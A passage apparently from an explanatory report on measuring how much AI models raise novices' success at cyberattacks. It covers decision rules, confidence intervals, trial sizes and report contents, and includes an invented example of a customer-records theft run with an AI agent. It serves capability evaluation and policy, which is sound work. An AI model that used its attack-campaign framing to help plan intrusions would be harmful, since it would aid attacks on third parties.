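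The researchers fixed this rule before collecting the data, so they could not choose a convenient threshold afterwards. The rule also requires a minimum improvement, so a trivial one does not count as a warning even if a huge trial detects it. A version for cyberattacks could be more realistic, because participants can carry out their attacks on a cyber range, whereas experts had to guess whether the chemical or radiological plans would work.

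However, the rule is designed to confirm uplift, and failing to confirm uplift does not show that there is none. Suppose a cyber policy adopts the rule with a threshold of a 10-percentage-point increase in novices' success rate. The table shows four invented trials, without the correction for multiple comparisons.

| Trial | Estimated uplift | 95 percent confidence interval | Result under the rule | Does it rule out 10 points or more? |
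|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 points | −2 to 38 | Not exceeded | No |
| B | 12 points | 2 to 22 | Exceeded | No |
| C | 18 points | 12 to 24 | Exceeded | No |
| D | 3 points | −2 to 8 | Not exceeded | Yes |

Trials A and D get the same result, but only D is reassuring. Trial A uses the figures from the earlier example with 39 novices in each group. If every size of uplift had seemed equally plausible beforehand, A's data would imply about a 79 percent chance that the true uplift is above 10 points, so treating A as evidence of safety would be a serious mistake. Trial B has the opposite problem, though a milder one. It exceeds the threshold because its estimate is above 10 and its interval excludes zero, but the true uplift could be as small as 2 points.

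The correction for multiple comparisons makes it easier to miss a real effect. Researchers who make 20 comparisons would have to divide the 5 percent significance level by 20. If a trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a certain uplift in a single comparison, that chance would fall to about 41 percent for each of the 20. The correction is sensible because it reduces false alarms, but it makes a negative result less informative.

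To show that uplift is below a threshold, researchers need the whole confidence interval to lie below it, which takes a large trial. If novices succeed 20 percent of the time and AI makes no difference, ruling out an uplift of 10 percentage points with 80 percent power would take about 250 people per group, or more than three times as many people in total as RAND had. If the true uplift were 5 points, it would take nearly 1,100 per group, because the trial would have to distinguish an uplift of 5 points from one of 10.

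Ruling out success in solo tests is much cheaper. A model that fails all 10 of its runs on a range could still have a true success rate as high as about 26 percent, which is far from safe. Fifty-nine failures in a row would lower that limit to 5 percent. At $85 a run, the earlier cost of a full attempt at The Last Ones, 59 runs would cost about $5,000. But the result would apply only to that range, scaffold and token budget.

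How to treat uncertain evidence about a model's danger is a policy choice. In August 2026, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a standard that requires showing that a model is below the threshold. Applying that standard to small trials alone would hold back almost every model, including harmless ones that could help defenders. A company could instead weigh the two possible mistakes. If releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would be nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the company should restrict a model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 10 percent. Trial A would easily justify restrictions under that rule, although its result was not statistically significant.

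The same problem applies when developers retest a model after adding safeguards. Amazon's researchers report that follow-up tests no longer exceeded their thresholds after changes to the model's training and content filters. That is encouraging, but a smaller or noisier retest could produce the same result even if the safeguards had done nothing. Reporting the remaining uplift and its confidence interval would be more informative than reporting only that it was below the threshold.

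### What a report should state

Developers often leave out the information needed to make these judgements. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* cites a review of model reports on chemical and biological tests, in which no report met all the criteria of a proposed reporting standard called STREAM. For cyber threats, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. That is a good start, but a reader who wants to use a figure for the human share, compression or required skill would need at least the following:

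- what the investigators counted (time, actions, decisions or replaced labour) and the rule they used
- the baseline, including who would have done the work without AI, what tools they would have had and how the investigators estimated their time
- which stages of the campaign the figure covers, and whether it includes choosing the target and using what the attacker took
- how many approval points there were and what people decided at each, along with any time they spent checking the AI's work
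- how much labour went into the scaffold and other preparation, and how many campaigns shared it
- the operator's skill, both in hacking and in using AI
- the success rate, including failed attempts
- a range for the figure, with the main sources of uncertainty

A report on a model test should also state the token budget and whether the safeguards were on.

A report on the invented theft of customer records could cover all this in one paragraph. The criminal, an experienced intruder who was new to AI agents, spent 10 hours on work that would have taken a similar expert with conventional tools 70 to 150 hours. Both figures cover the work from choosing the company to copying the records, but not selling them. The agent stopped for approval 5 times, and the 10 hours include checking its work. Building the scaffold took another 60 hours, or 3 hours for each of 20 campaigns, 5 of which succeeded.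 The human share of replaced labour in this campaign was 7 to 14 percent without the set-up work and 9 to 19 percent with it. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the expert's time.
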